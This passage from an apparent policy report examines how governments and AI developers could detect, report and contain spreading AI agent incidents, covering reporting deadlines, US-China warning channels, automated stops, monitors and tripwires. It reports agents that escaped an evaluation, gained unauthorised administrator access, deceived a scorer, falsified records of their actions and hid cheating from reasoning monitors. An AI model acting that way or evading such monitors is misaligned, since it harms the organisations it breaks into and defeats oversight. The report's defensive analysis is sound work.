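Few of the officials who receive these reports have the power to stop an outbreak. California and New York can seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York, according to Zhang and colleagues. Neither state's act lets the office that receives a report order a developer to shut down a model. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. This power is less useful against a spreading outbreak than against a dangerous product, because withdrawing a model from the market doesn't remove copies on hijacked machines. It is also unclear how far the EU's rules apply to a research prototype that nobody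 has put on the market, such as the main model in the July attack.

All these reports go to public authorities, so an organisation that agents have broken into may hear nothing unless the developer or an official decides to contact it.

### Eighty-four days to a warning

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

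The warning therefore took 84 days. OpenAI noticed the problem sometime in August, after 44 to 74 days, and told the government 10 to 40 days later. If the model had started a week-long outbreak on 18 June, the outbreak would have ended at least five weeks before OpenAI knew about it. No reporting deadline could have helped during that time, because the deadline would have started running only when OpenAI noticed.

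A deadline could have shortened the second delay. Even if OpenAI had found out on the last day of August, a five-day limit would have expired by 5 September, though a 15-day limit might have made no difference. But the American and European rules require reports to American and European authorities, so none of them would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia.

OpenAI may have used the time to establish what the model had done, which is reasonable before alarming a government. But a website's owner can often find this out more easily, because it has the site's logs. If the portal kept its logs for 90 days, as many companies do, Australian officials had six days left to save the records of 18 June. A one-paragraph warning in August would have given them up to six weeks.

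Long delays in disclosure seem to be common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Manifold Security, which compiled the ledger, sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious, but disclosure delays are fairly easy to check.

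The 70-day median covers the time from an incident to its public disclosure, including the time the company took to notice. Victims may have heard sooner, because a company may call a victim on the first day and publish its account two months later. The true median is probably longer, because the ledger leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. The ledger closed on 30 October, so it could include an incident from September 2026 only if the company disclosed it within two months.

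### Why a company might wait

A company that quickly reports an AI incident may be giving evidence to people who could punish it. In the United States, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force is designing a process for reporting AI incidents. Its head, Jay Clayton, said in an October interview about AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The task force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

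The Justice Department has its own task force, which will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A company's lawyers will reasonably ask whether a hurried report could become evidence in a later trial, especially if half of it turns out to be wrong.

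Liability can also speed up a warning. If a company knows it will have to pay for the damage, it saves money by helping victims limit it. But it may stay silent if it hopes that nobody will trace the damage back to it. Governments could weaken that temptation by treating prompt reports more leniently than late ones. The EU code takes a small step in this direction with its principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this does not protect a company from a victim who sues.

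A developer can usually warn a victim promptly without revealing anything valuable about its model. On the first day, the victim needs to know which of its machines the agents reached, when, and which passwords they hold. Manifold found that companies had not fully revealed 92 per cent of the core details about their agents' set-up, such as the exact model, its instructions and its reasoning settings. Only 24 per cent of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause. Researchers need those details to prevent the next incident, but a victim hardly needs them on the first day.

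Telling the public is riskier, because an announcement that names an unrepaired flaw may help both criminals and the agents. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm read published security warnings and used them to attack. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that putting customers' safety first may mean contacting a product's users before publishing anything. In a fast outbreak, though, a developer that cannot identify all the victims may have to publish early, because some of them will get no other warning.

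### American plans

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. In one scenario, an AI company lets a new model take over much of its research and gradually loses control of it. Some employees want to warn the government but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The government had no formal plan for such a case, and its National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI.

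The researchers made ten recommendations, including a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated emergency unit, inspectors inside AI companies, regular drills, and plans with agreed triggers. They also wanted the government to settle which agency is responsible for what. A year later, Somani and colleagues at RAND recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who raise the alarm, and help track where computing power is. They noted that detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

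The US government has since acted on parts of this. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Early access might help officials understand a model before it causes trouble. It would have helped less in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the attack.

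The same order created Gold Eagle, through which agencies and companies coordinate their response to security flaws in critical infrastructure (White House, 2026). AI agents exploit such flaws, so Gold Eagle could spread part of a warning quickly. But its purpose is to get flaws repaired, so someone else would still have to find and stop the agents.

The October practices cover drills, ways to score an incident's severity, channels for incoming reports, and external auditors. They also give several agencies a shared definition of a control incident, which RAND had asked for. They are voluntary and aimed at organisations that train and test AI, so they give little guidance to a water company that discovers someone else's AI agents on its network.

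The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October, is now responsible for addressing the largest gaps. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and others. Its tasks include planning responses to AI-enabled threats. Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, calls incident reporting a central priority and says the task force is considering making it mandatory. His examples include 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

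The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027. In early December it was still an advisory body with two months left. Even if it recommends mandatory reporting, the government will need time to adopt the rules, and Congress may have to pass a law. If an outbreak happens in the meantime, the official who hears about it will probably have to work out during the emergency which agency leads the response. Clayton's position could help, since he runs the intelligence agencies and reports to the president. Companies therefore have one obvious person to call, though he may not have the power to order a shutdown.

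### China's emergency system

China has added AI incidents to its existing emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency work into preparing, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Guidelines from a national standards committee apply the same four phases to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatically monitoring a model's inputs and outputs.

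Chinese officials have some advantages over American officials. They have a standing chain of command and a common vocabulary, and they have used both in real disasters. Chinese regulators also moved quickly in early 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in the country's companies and local governments. They restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, and China's computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete important data.

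But restricting a product that people have chosen to install is much easier than finding hidden copies of an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and most of China's AI rules concern harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues consider emergency preparation for catastrophic risks underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to safeguards that apply at set thresholds. Earthquakes are immediately obvious and stay in one region, so experience with them may not help officials recognise an outbreak that is spreading quietly through data centres in several provinces.

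In a fast outbreak, a centralised system can move resources quickly once a senior official has decided to act, but a local official who fears blame may delay the report that would prompt that decision. American companies have the same incentive to delay, as their lawyers' caution shows. Neither country has publicly tested its arrangements against an AI outbreak in real time, so nobody knows which would respond sooner.

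### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed the plan the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely, except that the American one uses "SI" instead of "AI". The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

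Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff it, what counted as a serious incident, or what should happen after a warning. After Trump and Xi met again that month, Bessent said they had agreed never to let AI take major military actions on its own, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

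By 4 December, there was no public sign that the channel was working or that the November exchange on AI had taken place, though officials might have met privately. Military contacts were further along. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese defence officials spent two days in Washington in early November discussing crisis communication, and that others met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. In an emergency, either government could send a warning about AI through these contacts or through its embassy, but the recipients would know about ships and aircraft and would have to find someone to explain the warning.

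The US-China channel also depends on unfinished domestic reporting rules, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an outbreak that an American company has kept secret. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments must first require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

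Experts disagree about what the threshold might be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident in China like the one at the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

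Triolo's threshold would be more useful in a fast outbreak, because access comes before harm. It would also produce more messages, but two small teams could easily handle them, since Manifold's ledger averages about four incidents a month worldwide and only some of those would concern both countries. It may be harder to persuade either government to tell its main rival that a leading company has lost track of its agents, because the message could reveal what an unreleased model can do and which defences failed. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

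### Mistaking an accident for an attack

A government that finds foreign AI agents in its power stations may conclude that another state has attacked it. In an article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for giving notice of an incident and no common understanding of how to respond, so either could misread a technical failure as an attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, mistaking a technical failure for an attack, or an attack for a technical failure, would have led the players to the wrong response.

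A warning through the channel would help only if the other side believed it. As an example with invented figures, suppose Chinese officials find American AI agents in an electricity company's control systems and think there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States sent them deliberately. The United States then tells them it was an accident. It would say this in 95 per cent of real accidents, but also in 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, since an attacker has good reason to deny responsibility. The message should therefore lower the officials' estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 46 per cent.

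The Chinese would learn more if Washington did something that an attacker would be reluctant to do. Washington could list every machine the agents had reached, including some that the Chinese had not found, and announce when the agents would stop. If it would do this in 60 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, and the agents then stopped on time, the chance that the outbreak was an attack would fall to 14 per cent.

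However, the developer can do this only if it still has enough control to find and stop its agents. If it doesn't, and the officials know that such proof is normally available, the lack of it should raise their estimate to 69 per cent. The worst outbreaks, in which the developer has really lost control, could therefore look the most like attacks.

Sharing evidence of the failure as it unfolds might reduce that danger. A government could pass on the developer's first alert, show that the same agents were damaging American companies, and offer technical help in blocking them. An attacker could fake some of this evidence, but would struggle to fake dozens of independent victims at home. The offer of help would be awkward to accept, because a country that may be under attack should not let the suspected attacker's engineers near its damaged power grid.

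Officials could better judge another government's messages about an AI outbreak if the two governments had already exchanged messages about minor incidents and checked whether they were true. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. A few accurate notices about agents that got into a website and did no damage would show each side how quickly the other reports, how much it leaves out and who answers the phone at night.

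## Can the response be made faster without creating new dangers?

People can gain time against an AI outbreak by responding faster, slowing the agents down, or doing part of the work in advance. The fastest responses are automatic, but a machine that can stop agents within a second can make a serious mistake just as quickly. It is probably best to let machines make small stops that people can easily reverse, and to leave larger stops to people who already know when they may order them.

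### OpenAI's half-hour targets

OpenAI set new targets after the July attack. AI monitors check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever answers is allowed to end the experiment. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page within a short time.

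A team that met both targets would pause the agents within about an hour of the flag. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs. Under the new rule, staff would also have to show that the alarm was false before letting an evaluation continue. On 27 June, people who knew that agents were misusing the package server could still let the evaluation continue.

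Both half-hour targets start only after a monitor flags something, so they don't limit how long an outbreak can go unnoticed. When OpenAI published them in August, it was still extending the monitoring to all agents that use tools. It was also building a way to halt at once every evaluation of a given type or every agent of a given kind. That could help with the slowest part of the July response, the ten days it took to find and shut down the last version of the model.

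If OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, a team that met the targets would have paused the agents most of a day before it happened. But the company made this estimate with hindsight, and the agents were easy to catch because they wrote openly in their reasoning about how they meant to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised that week among agents assigned to hack things. That number matters because a monitor that paged someone every ten minutes would also have caught the attack. A fairer test would run the monitor, without further adjustment, on a mix of ordinary work and incidents its developers hadn't studied, and count the catches and false alarms.

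### A response in seconds

Hundreds of agents can take thousands of steps in half an hour. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested an automated response that takes seconds. A developer writes rules in plain language. Each rule names the tool that activates it, the condition that counts as an incident, and the remedy. For example, after an agent runs code, a rule might require the agent to check whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder and, if so, delete the copy. After applying the remedy, the agent abandons its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

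The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5. It detected more than 90 per cent of the incidents, and its success rates for repairing damage and preventing a repeat were also above 90 per cent. The table gives the average delays.

| Kind of agent | Detecting the incident | Containing and repairing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
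| Handles objects in a simulated environment | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 37.7 seconds |

Xiao and colleagues timed the response to a single step, whereas security firms time whole break-ins, so these seconds shouldn't be compared with the 14 days that intruders typically stay in a network. Xiao and colleagues warn against such comparisons. AIR also checks a step only after the agent has taken it. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, such as reading a secret file or posting it online, nobody could undo the damage, so AIR could only try to prevent a repeat.

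The greater difficulty in an outbreak is that AIR relies on the agent to judge its own behaviour and clean up after itself. That is reasonable when an honest agent has made a mistake, but it would have been a poor defence against the July agents, some of which falsified records of what they had done. A separate monitor could apply similar rules, as long as it could cut the agent's connection without the agent's help.

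AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks. That is a good sign, but a system that wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 85 of them without a false alarm. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real ones, because dangerous runs are so rare. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer, which would tempt a company in a hurry to switch the checks off.

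When the researchers took away the written remedies and the agents had to work out their own, repairs succeeded much less often and took longer. People containing an outbreak at three in the morning would probably also do better with written steps.

### A five-second pause and a 45-minute loss

Financial markets have used automatic stops for much longer than AI companies have. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. By 2:45 pm, a single automated program had sold about 35,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth roughly $1.9 billion, as the market fell. The contract's price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange operator CME Group. The exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading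 resumed, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was too short for anyone to work out the cause, but it didn't depend on anyone doing so. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). CME Group (2010) says the pause gave buyers time to come in. An official advisory committee agreed that it had worked well but thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The pause covered only that exchange. Some individual shares kept falling elsewhere, and a few briefly sold for a cent.

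The brokerage firm Knight Capital had no such stop on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the last, which still had an old, defective function. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, on which it lost more than $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

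From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, which the position would have reached in about a second if it grew steadily, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

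Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A technician with permission to disconnect the system before understanding the fault could have saved much of the money.

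### What a market has that an outbreak lacks

The pause in the Flash Crash worked because every trade in that contract went through one exchange, whose software could measure the price and stop all trading at once. Nothing irreversible happened during the pause. Some people also wanted to buy at such low prices, so waiting helped to correct the problem. Some shares kept falling elsewhere, but the exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

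An AI outbreak that has spread to several companies lacks most of these advantages. No single organisation can freeze all the agents, and no single number measures how serious the outbreak is. If one company pauses its agents for five seconds, those elsewhere carry on, and nobody steps in to repair the damage as buyers can in a market. An adversarial AI could use the pause to prepare its next move. Nobody can undo the theft of private code afterwards.

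Conditions inside a single developer's data centre are closer to those on an exchange. The developer controls the machines and can freeze a run without losing the work. In July, the agents' messages and much of their internet access passed through one package server, so closing it early would have hampered all of them. But the stop would have had to last until somebody had investigated. A market pause can end automatically because prices may have recovered by then, but an agent that was breaking into a network will probably resume when the pause ends.

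### Stops approved in advance

A pre-authorised action is a step that a responder or a machine may take at once because someone has already approved the conditions for it. It saves time in an emergency because people have already debated the downsides and the evidence. An AI company might approve a list like this hypothetical one.

| Sign of trouble | Approved action | Who starts it | Who may reverse it |
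|---|---|---|---|
| An agent contacts a machine that its task does not involve | Pause that agent | Software, at once | On-call engineer |
| An agent has administrator rights that nobody gave it | Pause the whole evaluation and close the services its agents share | On-call engineer, or software if nobody answers within 10 minutes | Head of security |
| Model weights may be leaving the company | Cut the data centre's outside connections | On-call engineer, without asking anyone | Two senior managers |
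| Agents are active in other companies' networks | Stop the model everywhere and warn those companies | Head of security or a deputy | Chief executive |

The list makes stopping easier than restarting. A junior engineer can halt an evaluation alone on a Saturday night, but must persuade someone more senior to resume it. This suits AI agents, because restarting an evaluation too soon is usually worse than restarting it a few hours late. It would be a poor rule for an AI that helps run a hospital, where a long stop could kill people.

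The July case suggests that such rules could work, but that one rule is not enough. Agents created an administrator account on OpenAI's package server on 26 June, almost 15 days before they ran their first command at Hugging Face. A rule against such accounts would have stopped the evaluation that evening. But after OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents tried to regain administrator access and did not succeed until 13 July, so the same rule would have missed most of the attack. A rule about outside connections might have caught them on 8 July, but only if it could distinguish their requests from the server's ordinary downloads. Good rules are also easy to choose in hindsight, and OpenAI's claim about its monitoring has the same weakness.

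Automatic stops will sometimes misfire. Pausing a single agent by mistake wastes a little computing time and an engineer's attention, but a software fault that closes a data centre could do as much damage as a small outbreak. Stops should therefore be automatic only when a false alarm would do little harm, and people should trigger the larger ones.

Someone might also trigger a stop on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so a stranger can lock out the owner by typing nonsense. Similarly, a criminal could fake the signs of an outbreak to take a bank's AI agents offline. Agents could also set off so many alarms that staff make the alarm less sensitive. A company can reduce the damage by pausing only the source of the suspicious activity and by treating a burst of false alarms as a possible attack. It could also cap the number of agents that software may pause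 without a person's approval, but then a real outbreak might spread to more agents than the cap allows while the engineer is still asleep.

### Monitors that miss the same things

Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. Suppose one monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous runs and the company adds a second that is equally good. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. If the second misses half of the runs that the first misses, both miss 5 per cent. If they are copies of the same model with the same instructions, they may miss nearly the same 10 per cent, so the second would add little protection.

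A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches could help them misbehave if whatever made them do so also affected the monitor. Using models from different developers lowers this risk, though such models may have learned from similar data.

If a company trains its agents too hard against a monitor that reads their reasoning, it may also stop getting alarms even though the misbehaviour continues. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that if developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it can learn to cheat without writing about it.

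Companies can add simple checks so that they don't depend entirely on AI judgement. OpenAI, for example, is installing deceptive tripwires. A typical one is a fake password that no legitimate program has reason to use. If someone tries it, ordinary software can raise the alarm without interpreting anyone's intentions, and false alarms should be rare. To avoid the tripwire, an agent has to treat every password it finds with suspicion, which may slow it down.

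### When automatic defences meet

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, warned in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war", in which two countries' autonomous weapons react to each other so quickly that a small clash becomes a war before commanders can intervene. He compared this to the Flash Crash, but noted that no referee can halt a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

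A harmless case shows how such escalation works. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon booksellers offering the same book about flies for more than a million dollars each. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other seller's program then set its own at 1.27 times that. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27. The higher price rose from $2.2 million to $23.7 million in ten days, until somebody noticed. Both programs were working as designed. In general, if one system answers each action with a response *a* times as strong, and the other with a response *b* times as strong, the exchange escalates whenever *a* × *b* is greater than 1.

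Automated cyber defences could get into a similar exchange. Suppose agents hijack machines at company A and use them to attack company B. If B's defences strike back at A's machines, A's defences may register this as an attack by B and retaliate, while the agents that started it move on. If the two companies are in rival countries, their governments may join in.

The obvious precaution is to let automatic defences act only on their owner's systems. Company B could block A's traffic and isolate its own machines without giving A's defences anything to retaliate against. This removes most of the danger of a flash war, but blocking can still spread. If a cloud provider automatically cuts off a customer, and software at companies that rely on that customer treats the lost connection as an attack, the disconnections could spread much further than the agents did. Companies that depend on each other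 should therefore test their automatic defences together. Vermeer's proposed hunter AI would need more caution than these defences, because it would have to act on other people's machines to be useful.

### Making agents slower

Other measures make it harder for agents to spread, so people have more time to respond and don't have to work faster. Many also apply to every agent all the time, so nobody has to judge whether an alarm is real.

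Passwords and access keys that expire are one example. In the invented outbreak with 20,000 usable machines, the number of copies at first grows by 5.8 per cent an hour. If copies lose their access at a steady rate, after 24 hours on average, and can't renew it, expiry removes about 4.2 per cent of them an hour and raises the initial doubling time from 12 hours to about 43. After a week there would be about 1,200 copies instead of 19,800. If they lost access after 12 hours on average, the outbreak would shrink.

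Real agents would try to get new keys. The passwords that helped the July agents get into Hugging Face were publicly available online and still worked, so expiry dates would probably have delayed the attack. Expiry dates would have done little on 19 July, when agents could issue themselves new administrator credentials at any time. Short-lived keys also require a service that constantly issues new ones. Legitimate work stops if that service fails, and if agents take control of it, expiry dates no longer limit their access.

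Spending limits restrict agents that rent their hardware. Suppose a cloud provider lets new accounts spend $500 a day until a person has checked them, and each copy needs one GPU at 1 to 2 dollars an hour. One account could then support 10 to 20 copies around the clock, so 1,600 copies would need roughly 80 to 150 accounts. Opening that many would give the provider many more chances to notice something odd. The limit doesn't affect agents running on stolen hardware, and it annoys honest customers who need a lot of computing power quickly.

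Developers can also limit how long an agent works on a task. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Long runs also tended to involve hard tasks, so a time limit alone might help less than this finding suggests. But an agent that has spent days on an apparently impossible task is worth pausing, since little would be lost if the task really is impossible.

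Apollo Research has organised restrictions of this kind into a framework with three parts. The deployment context is where and why people use an AI, such as to run a power grid. Affordances are what the AI's tools make possible, and permissions are what it may do with them. A company should first ask whether a failure in that setting could spread to connected systems, then remove every tool the AI doesn't need, and finally limit what it may do with the rest. The last two steps should catch problems like the one at PocketOS, where the coding agent that deleted the database had a key that could do far more than its task required.

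People can apply this approach without agreeing on how capable or trustworthy an AI is, but commercial pressure discourages it because an agent with fewer tools and more requests for approval is less useful. Apollo Research expects society to drift towards a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability for one malfunction to cause a serious loss of control. Apollo recommends delaying that state and, if it arrives, keeping layers of defence in place indefinitely. Even a small risk adds up over such a period. If every major change to the systems carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster, a hundred changes would carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

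### Drills

Apollo also recommends emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and only practice can show whether they are. A company could page its on-call engineer at three on a Sunday morning and time how long it takes to pause every agent that uses a particular model. It could also hide a running version of the model in an obscure project and see whether anyone finds it. OpenAI might have found the checkpoint it shut down on 29 July much sooner if staff had practised such a search in June.

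Drills can also cause incidents. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend and was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost it nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send faulty orders, and less than a year later another system did. Drills should therefore use data that cannot enter live systems, and somebody should check afterwards that everything is back to normal. People should also ask what else could fail in the same way.

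### Pacing AI development

Developers could gain time by improving their models more slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed.

Pacing would lengthen the warning period and give people more time to learn from each incident before the next generation of agents arrives, though it would not slow an outbreak that had already begun. The independent report on the July attack took six weeks to produce. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete grew by about 40 per cent in that time. If it doubled only every six months, it would grow by about 17 per cent in six weeks, and companies would be applying the lessons to agents much more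 like the ones studied.

Opponents argue that if a careful company slows down alone, a less careful one will take the lead. International agreements might prevent that, but governments would have to verify them, and rivals have reasons to cheat. Slower development would also delay medical and other benefits, and might deprive defenders of better tools. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July attack in hours, and newer models could find and repair security flaws before agents exploit them. If companies kept building data centres while holding back their models, there would also be more hardware for an outbreak to use by the time the next model arrived.

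These objections are stronger against a general halt than against brief delays tied to particular preparations. A developer can give defenders early access to a new model and wait before letting thousands of agents use it freely. OpenAI did something similar after July. It kept the ExploitGym tests switched off and decided case by case which other work could resume, with restrictions and extra monitoring. A company could go further and promise not to run more capable agents until it had shown, in an unannounced drill, that it could stop all its current ones within an hour. Competitors would have more reason to match the promise if an outside evaluator timed the drill.
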